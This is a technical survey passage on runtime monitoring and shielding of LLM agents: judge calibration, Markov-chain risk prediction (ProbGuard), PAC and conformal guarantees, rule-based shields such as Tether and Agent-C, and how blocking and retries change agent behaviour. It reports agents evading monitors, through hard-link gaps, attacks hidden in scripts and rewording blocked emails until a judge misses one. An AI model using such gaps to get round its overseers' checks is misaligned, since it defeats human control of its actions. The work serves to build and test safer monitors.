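Activation-based judges can still be useful. For high-stakes requests, adding activations raised detection at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. Extracting them added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time.

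Training a judge for the low false-alarm range can help, but not reliably. For refusals, Gao retrained the judge to rank well only where false alarms are below 10%. Its overall AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but at the 10% false-alarm budget, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version aimed at the 5% budget lowered detection from 72% to 57%. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, so even the improvement needs confirmation on new data.

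A monitor also tends to detect less when safe runs have more chances to trigger a false alarm. In the AgentDojo test, the threshold had to allow for the most suspicious-looking safe attempt among the ten in each case. At a 5% budget, a judge using only the visible text detected 5% of the positive cases. When Gao kept one attempt per case and recalibrated, the same judge detected 36%, although this is based on only 14 positive cases. Long runs could have the same effect, because each additional step gives an acceptable run another chance to look suspicious. An operator who calibrates on 10-step runs should recalibrate before monitoring 40-step runs.

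## Predicting violations with a learned model of the agent

The alarms in the previous section score what the agent has already done. An operator who knows how runs usually continue can also estimate the chance of a violation later in the run, while there is still time to prevent it. Suppose the office assistant has read a file of customer records and starts an email to an outside address. It hasn't broken a rule yet, but past runs may show that this situation often ends in a leak.

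### From recorded runs to a Markov chain

No two runs are identical, so to compare them the operator chooses a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, and describes each moment of a run only by their values. For the office assistant, the predicates might be whether it has read private data, whether the current draft has an outside recipient, and whether the user has revoked access. Three predicates give at most eight combinations of values, called symbolic states.

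A predicate such as "this is private data" depends on a detector that can make mistakes. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and this limit holds however the detectors' errors are correlated.

The operator then counts how often recorded runs move from each state to each of the others. Dividing each count by the number of visits to the state the run left gives a transition probability. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. The table shows a small example, in which a run ends when it finishes safely or violates a rule.

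| From | Normal | Risky | Finished | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Risky | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

Let x be the probability of an eventual violation from the normal state and y the probability from the risky state. Each equals the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

x = 0.75x + 0.05y

y = 0.60x + 0.30y + 0.10

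The first equation gives x = 0.2y, and substituting this into the second gives 0.58y = 0.10. The probability of an eventual violation is therefore 17.2% from the risky state and 3.4% from the normal state. From the risky state, the chance of a violation is 10% at the next step and 14.2% within three steps, so most of the risk is immediate.

This kind of calculation is called probabilistic model checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of formal methods for agents, recommends it when an agent's behaviour is random and a yes-or-no verdict would be uninformative.

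A monitor can act whenever the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ at 90%, the monitor in this example acts in the risky state, where that probability is 82.8%, but not in the normal state, where it is 96.6%.

### How estimation errors carry over

Suppose the operator estimates from data that the risky state leads to a violation 5% of the time instead of 10%, and that the agent stays there 35% of the time. The second equation becomes y = 0.60x + 0.35y + 0.05. The predicted probability of a violation falls to 9.4% from the risky state and 1.9% from the normal state. Both fall by slightly less than half, because a run that stays in the risky state can still violate a rule later. With this error of five percentage points in one transition, the predicted probability of staying safe from the risky state rises to 90.6%, so the same monitor would never act.

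*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which presents a method for fitting Markov chains to agent runs, gives a formula that approximates the effect of such an error. In this example, the effect is the product of three numbers: the size of the error, the expected number of steps spent in the risky state, and the difference in risk between violating now and staying in that state. A run that starts in the normal state spends an average of 0.34 steps in the risky state, so the error lowers the predicted risk by about 0.05 × 0.34 × 0.83, or 1.4 percentage points. The resulting prediction is 2.0%, close to the exact answer of 1.9%.

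Errors of this size are realistic. In the paper's simulated data for seven agent designs, the 95% interval for a typical transition probability was about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest was 34 points.

Simple counting can also put the risk of a rare violation at zero. Thirty runs of the example chain would visit the risky state only about ten times, and there is a 35% chance that none of the runs would contain a violation.

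A common remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small number, usually 1, to the count of every transition that the operator knows is possible. If a state has three possible transitions, one of them a violation, and ten visits have produced no violation, the estimated chance of a violation at the next step is 1/13, or 7.7%. The estimate would be the same even if the true rate were one in a thousand. With little data, smoothing prevents false reassurance but can cause many unnecessary alarms.

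### PAC bounds for a learned chain

In *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) calculate how many runs are enough for the probability predicted by the chain to be within ε of the true one, except with probability δ. That number depends greatly on how many predictions the guarantee has to cover.

#### One prediction from the start of a run

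The less demanding bound applies to the probability, predicted at the start of a run, that the run will end in a failure. Bazille and colleagues prove that a chain built by simple counting predicts exactly the share of recorded runs that failed, because it reproduces the average number of visits to each state and how often each state led to a failure. If 4 of 100 recorded runs failed, the chain gives a risk of 4%.

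The operator therefore needs only as many runs as it takes to estimate a single percentage. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality for a similar estimate, which requires

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. An accuracy of 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 runs. With 30 runs, the same formula guarantees an accuracy of only 25 points.

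This bound is of limited use to a runtime monitor. At the start of a run, the operator could get the same number by counting failures, without building a chain. The chain becomes useful in the middle of a run, when the agent has entered the risky state, but the bound does not cover predictions made at that point.

#### Every prediction at once

The bound that requires more runs covers every property that can be written in computation tree logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent never reaches an unsafe state". Its proof also limits the error of such predictions from every state, which a monitor needs. To use this bound, the operator must know in advance which transitions are possible. For linear temporal logic, another common formal language, Bazille and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can guarantee accuracy for all properties at once.

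The proof first bounds the error in each transition probability and then bounds how much the chain can amplify those errors. The maximum amplification is called the conditioning number, B. It is large when the agent can stay for a long time in states where the outcome is undecided. In the example chain, a run has a 20% chance of ending at the next step from the normal state and a 10% chance from the risky state. B is determined by the lower chance, so B = 1/0.10 = 10.

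The number of visits required to each state is

(1.1 × B)² × H,

where H is the number of observations needed to estimate one transition, and the factor 1.1 allows for smoothing. For the risky state, with an accuracy of 10 points and 95% confidence overall, H is about 253, so the operator needs about 31,000 visits. At 0.34 visits per run, that takes about 89,000 runs. Even then, an accuracy of 10 points is too coarse to be useful for a risk of 3.4%.

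### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for AI agents in *ProbGuard* (2025, revised for the software engineering conference ASE 2026). The system takes its predicates from the operator's definition of unsafe states. It learns a chain with Laplace smoothing and uses the program PRISM to calculate the probability of staying safe from each state. The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt if that probability falls below θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter.

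The paper's running example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Its chain records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. In the recorded data, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began with it in the kitchen and the stove off, which gives a transition probability of 16.8%.

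Calculating a prediction during a run took about 430 milliseconds. For chains of up to 32 states, calculating every state's prediction in advance reduced this to less than 50 milliseconds, because the monitor only has to look up the result.

#### Stopping or re-prompting a household agent

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They learned a chain for each task from 30 runs. The last column of the table shows the drop in completed tasks divided by the drop in unsafe runs.

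| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Completed tasks lost per violation prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

The strictest setting, θ = 0.9, cut unsafe runs by 94% but prevented most of the useful work. Cancelling runs at random would lose about 1.5 completed tasks for every violation prevented, so this setting was only slightly more selective than chance. One likely reason is that the threshold was too strict for this agent, which had on average a 59% chance of completing a task safely without a monitor. An accurate chain would therefore put many runs below the 90% threshold at the first step.

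Re-prompting was much more selective, cutting unsafe runs by 65% while keeping 80% of the completed tasks. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the transition behind the unfavourable prediction, so the agent can turn off the stove and continue. But re-prompting also changes how the agent behaves for the rest of the run, so a chain learned from unmonitored runs doesn't describe its behaviour after the warning.

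#### Warning times in simulated driving

The other tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The researchers learned a chain from 30 runs of each scenario and measured how many seconds before a violation the monitor first gave a warning. These tests show that the method can work with different kinds of agents, but they provide little evidence about language-model agents.

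| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Not stopping for a red light, scenario A | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Not stopping for a red light, scenario B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Not stopping for a red light, scenario C | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario A | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Collision, scenario B | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
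| Not yielding in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| **False alarms on safe drives** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so it has no practical value. Only θ = 0.3 avoided false alarms, and at that setting three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One came 0.01 seconds before it, although the monitor needs about 0.1 seconds to make a prediction. The paper doesn't report how many safe drives the false-alarm rates are based on, so the true rate at θ = 0.3 could be well above zero.

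Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an older driving monitor. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. They don't give false-alarm rates for REDriver, so it isn't clear which monitor is better.

#### Thirty runs instead of thousands

None of these chains meets the paper's own PAC bound. The uniform guarantee on household tasks requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task, to be accurate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The conditioning numbers range from 1 to 481. Wang and colleagues state that 30 runs are too few for certification and that their experiments test only whether the warnings are useful.

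For driving, the uniform guarantee would require too many runs. The car stays in the same symbolic state in more than 99.9% of control cycles, which gives conditioning numbers of 10 million to 100 million, and the sample size grows with the square of this number. Wang and colleagues therefore switch to simple counting and the bound for a single property, which needs fewer runs (185 to 1,016, by their calculation). They describe this as a guarantee for the property checked during a run, but the theorem they cite covers only the prediction from the starting state, so a warning in the middle of a drive would need separate evidence.

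The small samples also limit how reliable the individual predictions are. In one left-turn scenario, the chain's predicted collision risk was 47% with no priority traffic ahead and 57% when another vehicle had priority. Wang and colleagues present this as a well-calibrated explanation of the danger, but with only 30 runs, a ten-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Learning a separate chain for each task is another obstacle for the office assistant. Its users make new requests every day, so the operator would have to combine many kinds of tasks in one chain. These experiments don't test whether a few states can describe them all.

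### When the states leave something out

PAC bounds for mid-run predictions cover sampling error, but they assume that the agent behaves like a Markov chain on the chosen states. Suppose the office assistant's risky state means "about to email an outside address", and that in a third of visits to this state the assistant has private data in its notes. If those visits lead to a violation 30% of the time and the others never do, the learned chain assigns all of them a rate of 10%. More runs would make the operator more certain of the 10% estimate, even though the rate for any given visit is either 30% or 0%.

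The stove example has a similar weakness. Its states record only whether the time limit has passed, so the predicted risk is the same whether the robot left the kitchen one minute ago or nine. Adding the elapsed time to the state would fix this. Wang and colleagues do this for traffic rules by attaching a countdown to the learned chain. The countdown requires no extra data because a program can calculate it exactly, but the operator has to know that time matters. Adding facts whose changes must be learned from data leaves fewer visits to each state to learn from.

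Operators can test for some missing information. The method in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the chain with a model in which the next state depends on the last two states. It rejects the chain if the second model's better fit outweighs a penalty for its extra parameters. In 15 artificial datasets where the last two states mattered, this test rejected the chain every time. A second test, which compared only how long successful runs took, never rejected it. Both tests accepted the chain in all 30 datasets where it was correct.

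The test worked on known examples, but all the data were simulated, so the results don't establish that real agents behave like Markov chains. The test also looks back only one extra step. If the office assistant read private data 20 steps earlier, comparing the last two states might reveal nothing.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for autonomous systems that treats the true state as hidden behind noisy observations and gives each transition probability a range instead of a single value. The monitor reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges would give. If the operator in the worked example knew only that the risky state leads to a violation between 5% and 10% of the time, with the probability of staying there changing to compensate, the monitor would report a risk of 17.2% instead of 9.4%.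 If the true system lies within the ranges, the reported risk is never lower than what an ideal monitor would report from the same observations. The operator must still choose the right states, and wide ranges can cause many unnecessary alarms.

### Calibrating the prediction error instead

An older line of research does not rely on an accurate model. It began with physical systems such as vehicles and medical devices, where checking all possible futures during operation is usually too slow. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) review their solution in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*. They train a neural network to imitate the slow checker, then use conformal prediction to identify which of the network's answers are too uncertain to trust.

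The early versions predicted only whether a system would break a rule. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2022) extended the approach to systems with random behaviour and predicted by how much a rule would be kept or broken, a margin called robustness. For the office assistant's payment cap, the margin could be the smallest amount left under the cap at any point in the run. It is positive if the assistant kept to the cap and negative if it exceeded it.

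The network predicts a range for the margin from the current state. The operator checks how far the actual margins in separate calibration cases fell outside their predicted ranges, and widens every future range accordingly. Suppose the network predicts that the assistant will finish between $50 and $300 under the cap, and calibration adds $80 to each side. The range becomes −$30 to $380, which includes zero, so the monitor reports that the outcome is uncertain. If the whole range were below zero, the monitor would predict a violation.

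If the calibration cases are exchangeable, the widened range contains the true margin with the chosen probability, even if the network predicts poorly. The researchers assume that the system is Markovian, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. If the state omits relevant history, the ranges may be wider than necessary, but their average coverage remains valid. In a learned chain, the same omission can make the predictions wrong with no visible sign.

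This guarantee averages over all states, so if 5% of cases start from a risky state, a monitor with 90% coverage could be wrong in every one of them. A guarantee for one prediction also doesn't cover 40 predictions in the same run. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports results for calibration both at a random time and on whole episodes, and the whole-episode version is closer to what the office assistant needs. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) extends conformal monitors to systems whose behaviour can follow several distinct patterns, and Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2024) extend them to conditions that change after calibration.

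The office assistant's operator can also treat the chain's predicted risk as a judge's score and set the alarm threshold with conformal risk control, using runs that were not used to learn the chain. From each violating run, the operator keeps the highest risk that the chain predicted before the violation. If the runs are exchangeable, the limit on missed violations holds even if the chain is wrong, but a poor chain causes more unnecessary alarms. A chain with eight states can produce at most eight different risk values, so moving the threshold by one value might add many alarms.

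## Enforcing written rules before an action executes

A shield can enforce the office assistant's payment cap by checking each payment against the written rule before any money moves, so the cap needs no risk score or prediction. Shields work only for certain kinds of rule.

### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A rule divides all possible sequences of actions into permitted and forbidden ones. It is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no later action can correct. Under a cap of $500 per recipient per day, paying a supplier $300 and then $250 on the same day is a bad prefix, because the assistant has exceeded the cap whatever it does afterwards.

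A gate that decides whether to allow each irreversible action before it executes can enforce only safety properties. Ray proves this for a gate that must never let a bad prefix execute, whatever the agent proposes, and must never interfere with a sequence that follows the rule. To enforce a safety property, the gate tracks the executed actions and refuses a proposed action exactly when it would complete a bad prefix. Refusing is always safe in Ray's model because a blocked action has no outside effect.

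"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property. The confirmation may still come after any number of further actions, so no bad prefix exists. The gate must allow or refuse the payment before any confirmation can arrive. Refusing may interfere with an agent that would have confirmed the payment, but if the gate allows it and the confirmation never comes, the gate can't take the money back.

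The general proof works the same way. If a rule is not a safety property, some infinite sequence of actions is forbidden even though every finite beginning of it could still continue into a permitted sequence. The second requirement forces the gate to allow each action in turn, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence. The gate can't avoid this by making random decisions or by replacing an action with a safer one.

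The theorem builds on older work about ordinary programs. In 2000, Schneider proved that monitors that can only watch a program and stop it enforce only safety properties. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that edit automata, which can hold actions back and release them later, enforce more properties. An edit automaton could hold each payment until the assistant issues the confirmation. The operator of a simple gate can get much the same protection by changing the rule to require confirmation before payment, because the new rule is a safety property.

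A gate can enforce a deadline only if it controls what counts towards that deadline. It can enforce "confirm within the next five actions" by blocking all other actions until the confirmation arrives, but it can't enforce "confirm within an hour" because it can't stop time from passing.

### A shield for payments and revoked access

The office assistant's shield has one counter for each combination of recipient and day, and a switch that turns on when the user revokes access. It applies two tests:

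- refuse a payment if the recipient's counter plus the amount exceeds the cap;
- refuse every email and payment if the switch is on.

If an action passes, the shield lets it execute and adds the amount of any payment to the counter. In the run below, the cap is $500 and the user revokes access on Tuesday after the payment to Acme.

| Proposed action | Recipient's total for the day if it executes | Access revoked | Decision |
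|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: pay Acme $300 | $300 | no | allow |
| Monday: pay Birch $400 | $400 | no | allow |
| Monday: pay Acme $250 | $550 | no | refuse |
| Monday: pay Acme $200 | $500 | no | allow |
| Tuesday: pay Acme $100 | $100 | no | allow |
| Tuesday: email Acme a receipt | – | yes | refuse |
| Tuesday: pay Birch $50 | $50 | yes | refuse |

Acme's counter stays at $300 because the shield doesn't add the refused $250. If it had, it would have wrongly refused the $200 payment too. The shield must also check and update a counter in a single operation. Otherwise, two $300 payments submitted at the same moment could both pass because each would be checked against a total of zero.

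Shields in AI research began with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields that either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct an unsafe choice. They compute the shield in advance by treating the agent and its environment as opponents in a game and finding the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule. Planning ahead matters when doing nothing is dangerous. A car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge, so its shield needs a model of how the car moves. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. The office assistant's shield needs no such model, because refusing a payment can never break the cap.

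### Which rules an operator can check in advance

A shield enforces a faulty rule as strictly as a good one, so an operator would like to test rules before using them. One basic test is whether a rule can ever block anything, because a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can decide this for every rule if the rule language has two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

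Two such counters can imitate any computer program, so for any given program, someone could write a rule that the agent can break only if the program eventually halts. A tool that could always tell whether a rule can be broken could also tell whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible. This limits only analyzing rules in advance, and a shield can still enforce such a rule because it just updates the counters one action at a time.

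The office assistant's two rules can be written in a smaller language for which the analysis always finishes. In this language, counters only go up, each counter belongs to one key (such as a recipient and a day), and rules compare counters only with fixed numbers. Once a counter is above the cap, how far above doesn't matter, so with a $500 cap and whole-dollar payments the analysis needs only 502 values (0 to 500, and "more than 500"). It also needs to consider only one recipient, because any sequence of payments that breaks the cap includes payments to a single recipient that break it on their own.

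The memory this analysis needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, although the running time may grow exponentially. Ray shows that the language can express spending caps, daily quotas, a ban on sending after revocation, and a requirement to authenticate before accessing data. It cannot express some small additions, such as letting refunds lower a counter or requiring that one supplier never receive more than another. A shield could enforce both of these rules, but Ray's method could not check them in advance.

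### Rules for tool calls

Several systems already apply written rules to language-model agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. One rule makes the agent ask the user before transferring money to anyone outside the family. Rules can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

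The researchers tested handwritten rules on a simulated household agent. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules cut this to zero in all ten categories, while the agent's success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks being tested, so the result provides little evidence of how well the rules would handle unfamiliar hazards. In a separate test on code, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of risky cases that the model had not seen. Three of the same researchers later built ProbGuard, partly because rules like these often take effect only when a violation is imminent.

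*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the order of actions. One rule requires a customer service agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and to check that the order belongs to that customer. The paper's system, Agent-C, translates such rules into logical formulas, and a solver checks each proposed tool call against the run so far. If a call would break a rule, the model has to generate another.

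On retail and airline tasks, agents built on open models had an average compliance score of 38% with no guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C. Some of the difference between the two systems probably comes from their rule languages, because Agent-C's rules can also refer to stored data, such as who owns an order. Agent-C's design should produce a perfect score for any rule the solver enforces, so the score is better evidence that the software works than that the rules are right. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C also raised the share of tasks completed without breaking the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%.

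In one of the paper's examples, the formula differs from the policy it represents. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formula accepts the original method or any method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". A refund to a card that doesn't exist or belongs to someone else would therefore go through unless the refund tool makes its own check. The solver can't detect this error because such a refund complies with the formula.

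### Following data through an agent's commands

Coding agents are harder to control because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. A command that runs a script called "report" could upload a password file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. The shield records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. It holds each outgoing network request until it has checked that everything up to that point complies with the policy, and keeps the file changes only if the whole command passes.

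Tether's policies use labels instead of counters. Each file has one label for confidentiality, from public to secret, and another for whether its content is trusted. In the paper's main example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site but not a confidential list of servers. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the list and repeats the upload command. The overwritten file takes the list's label, so Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second.

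In this way, a single rule can follow data through any number of copies. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Amazon's Dogwood, which checks rules against the history of tool calls but doesn't label files, so its rules can follow data through only a fixed number of copies.

The agent's working memory has a label too. Once the agent has read a sensitive file, Tether treats everything the agent later writes or sends from memory as sensitive, even if the text is unrelated to the file. The office assistant's operator could use the same idea and check whether the assistant has read a private file, instead of whether each email contains private data. This check needs no judge, but after opening one customer record, the assistant couldn't send any outside email for the rest of the run. Tether has no counters for amounts yet, so it couldn't enforce the payment cap.

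#### What the proofs cover

The researchers wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs, so the proofs apply to the same definitions that run in operation. They proved four properties that hold for every policy:

- adding a permissive rule can't override an existing rule's refusal;
- no other rule can bypass a policy that the operator has made mandatory;
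- the order of the rules makes no difference;
- a refused action leaves all labels and privileges unchanged.

They also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy used in their tests, for runs of any length. One is that secret data never enters the agent's memory if none was there at the start. A language model wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. This is compatible with Ray's impossibility result, which rules out a method that works for every policy but allows proofs about a single policy.

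All the proofs assume that the agent's actions have been translated correctly. Early versions of the translation had gaps. When the researchers had an agent try to evade the monitor on ten tasks, 40% of its attacks succeeded at first. One gap involved hard links, which give the same file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, none of the attacks succeeded. This is encouraging, but ten tasks can't establish that no gaps remain. An operator also has to trust the operating system's kernel, the tracing tool, the network proxy and the Lean compiler.

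#### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two coding benchmarks to compare Tether with Anthropic's auto mode, the coding monitor described earlier. They ran auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5 and, in one configuration, also gave it Tether's policy as text.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
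| Auto mode, default | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with the policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose effects aren't visible in the command. But with the policy, it blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for and 7 were requests to undeclared sites. The other 17 were mostly broad searches that happened to open a secret file.

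The 100% figure applies only to runs in which Tether can model every action. The test left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block entirely but can't yet follow in detail. It also left out attacks that depend on meaning, such as putting malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other require this kind of judgement about content.

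Tether's policy was refined using runs from the benchmarks, so its error rates of 0% and 4.7% would probably both be higher on new tasks. One of the benchmarks also has only four adversarial tasks. The results are still good evidence that a shield can track data through arbitrary commands.

### Facts the shield has to trust

Ray's theorem applies to a gate that receives true answers to a fixed list of questions. For the payment cap, the answers are the amount, the recipient and the day. If one supplier appears as both "Acme" and "Acme Ltd", the gate keeps two counters for it, and the supplier can receive $1,000 in a day. If news of a revocation takes ten seconds to arrive, the assistant can keep sending emails for those ten seconds. Ordinary engineering can reduce such errors, for example by using account numbers instead of names.

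To enforce the rule about private data, the shield would need a judge's verdict as input. It would apply the rule even when that verdict was wrong, so the operator would still need to calibrate the judge.

Operators should therefore avoid using a judge for anything that a program can determine. Ray tested whether judges could use information about who had requested an action. The test used 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one call and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters gave both calls the same score in 108 pairs, and one with 0.5 billion did so in all 123. If software can reliably track where an instruction came from, this check doesn't have to depend on the quality of the judge.

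### Shields that depend on a model of the environment

Unlike the payment cap, which concerns only what the assistant does, some rules concern outcomes an agent can influence but not fully control. A warehouse robot, for example, can't rule out every collision, because other vehicles move unpredictably. A shield that blocked every action with any chance of leading to a collision might leave the robot unable to move.

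Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow some risk instead. They use a Markov decision process, which is like the Markov chain in the previous section except that the agent chooses an action in each state. They learn the other vehicles' behaviour from observations. For each available action, the shield calculates the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It then blocks any action that is much riskier than the safest one. With the shield's setting δ at 0.5, it blocks actions with more than twice the safest action's risk.

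These calculations depend on the model, so the risks they give may be wrong if the vehicles start to behave differently. The payment shield doesn't have this weakness because its counters only record past payments.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of shield doesn't limit the risk over a whole run, even with a perfect model. Suppose a robot's route ends with an unavoidable 10% risk of collision, and before that there are two optional shortcuts, each with its own 10% risk. At each shortcut, taking it and then acting as safely as possible gives a 19% risk, compared with 10% for the safest choice. The shield allows both shortcuts because 19% is less than double 10%. A robot that takes both collides in 27% of runs. If there were ten shortcuts and it took them all, it would collide in 69%.

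Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always keep the risk within a limit without sometimes blocking an agent that would have met it. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door that always leads to harm, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would take the harmful door only in the first room meets the limit exactly, while one that would take it in both rooms always causes harm. The shield can't distinguish these agents in the first room, because they differ only in what they would have done in the second. A strict rule such as the payment cap avoids this problem, because whether a run breaks it depends only on what happens in that run.

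One solution is to decide in advance which risky choices to permit, for example allowing the harmful door only in the first room. Heck and colleagues build shields that do this from logged runs, permitting another choice only if the total risk stays within the limit. The shield can learn between runs but must not change its decisions during a run. If it approved the harmful door in whichever room the agent reached, each approval would look acceptable on its own, but every run would end in harm.

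However, the true probabilities are usually unknown. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with a range and requires safety under the worst values in those ranges. The ranges come from sampled data with PAC guarantees, so the shield's guarantee is also PAC.

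## When blocking an action changes what the agent does next

A monitor works in a closed loop when its interventions affect what the agent does next. A shield still enforces the payment cap in a closed loop, however the assistant reacts to a refusal. A judge's error rate is less likely to hold because it comes from recorded runs, which the operator usually collects with no monitor in place. Once a monitor starts blocking actions, the assistant may rephrase an email, try another route or give up, and its later steps may look unlike anything in the recordings.

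### Stopping at the first alarm

A monitor can avoid this problem by working silently and ending the run at its first alarm, before the suspicious action executes. Everything before the alarm happens exactly as it would have without a monitor, so a threshold calibrated on unmonitored runs stays valid. Yu and colleagues prove this for CARB, their gate for limiting harm over a whole run.

The proof compares two runs of the same request, one with the monitor and one without, using the same random draws in the agent and its environment. Both runs start in the same state, so the agent proposes the same first action and the judge gives it the same score. If the score reaches the threshold, the monitored run ends there. Otherwise the action executes in both runs and returns the same observation, so both are again in the same state. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the monitored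 run is the unmonitored run cut off just before the first action that triggers an alarm.

This is why CARB can set its threshold by replaying recorded runs, and why the same recordings work for every candidate threshold.

The monitor must not affect the run before it raises an alarm. If the assistant receives a warning, or a slow judge makes a web page time out, the two runs can diverge before the alarm. The judge must also work from the same information in both cases, so during replay it can't use the result of an action that would not yet have executed in a live run. The guarantee ends with the alarm, so if a person then takes over and finishes the task, it doesn't cover their mistakes.

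The price is that every false alarm costs a whole task instead of one action.

### Retries after a block

Many monitors, including Anthropic's coding monitor described earlier, let the agent continue for this reason. The monitor in *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, returns an explanation and lets the agent propose a different action from the same state. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a monitor that allows a set number of retries before it permanently blocks the call and alerts a person.

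Each retry gives a fallible judge another chance to miss a violation. Suppose one run in ten contains an email with private data, and the judge misses 10% of such emails. The run-level risk estimated from the recordings is then 1%. If the assistant responds to each block by rewriting the email, up to four times, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each version, the probability that one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The run-level risk is then 4.1%. Ending the run at the third block would reduce it to 2.7%. The risk from real retries could be lower, because a judge that catches one version will probably catch a similar one, or higher, because an agent that knows why the monitor blocked an email can change exactly that part.

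Agents do retry blocked actions. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield on customer service tasks with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The 2-billion-parameter model made about 1.9 attempts per denied action when the shield reported only that the call had not executed, and 1.4 when the shield also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Across all five models, the added feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the share of denied actions that the agent later carried out correctly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Repeating a forbidden call can't get it past a shield, so these retries only wasted time. With a judge, each reworded attempt would have been another chance for a forbidden call to get through.

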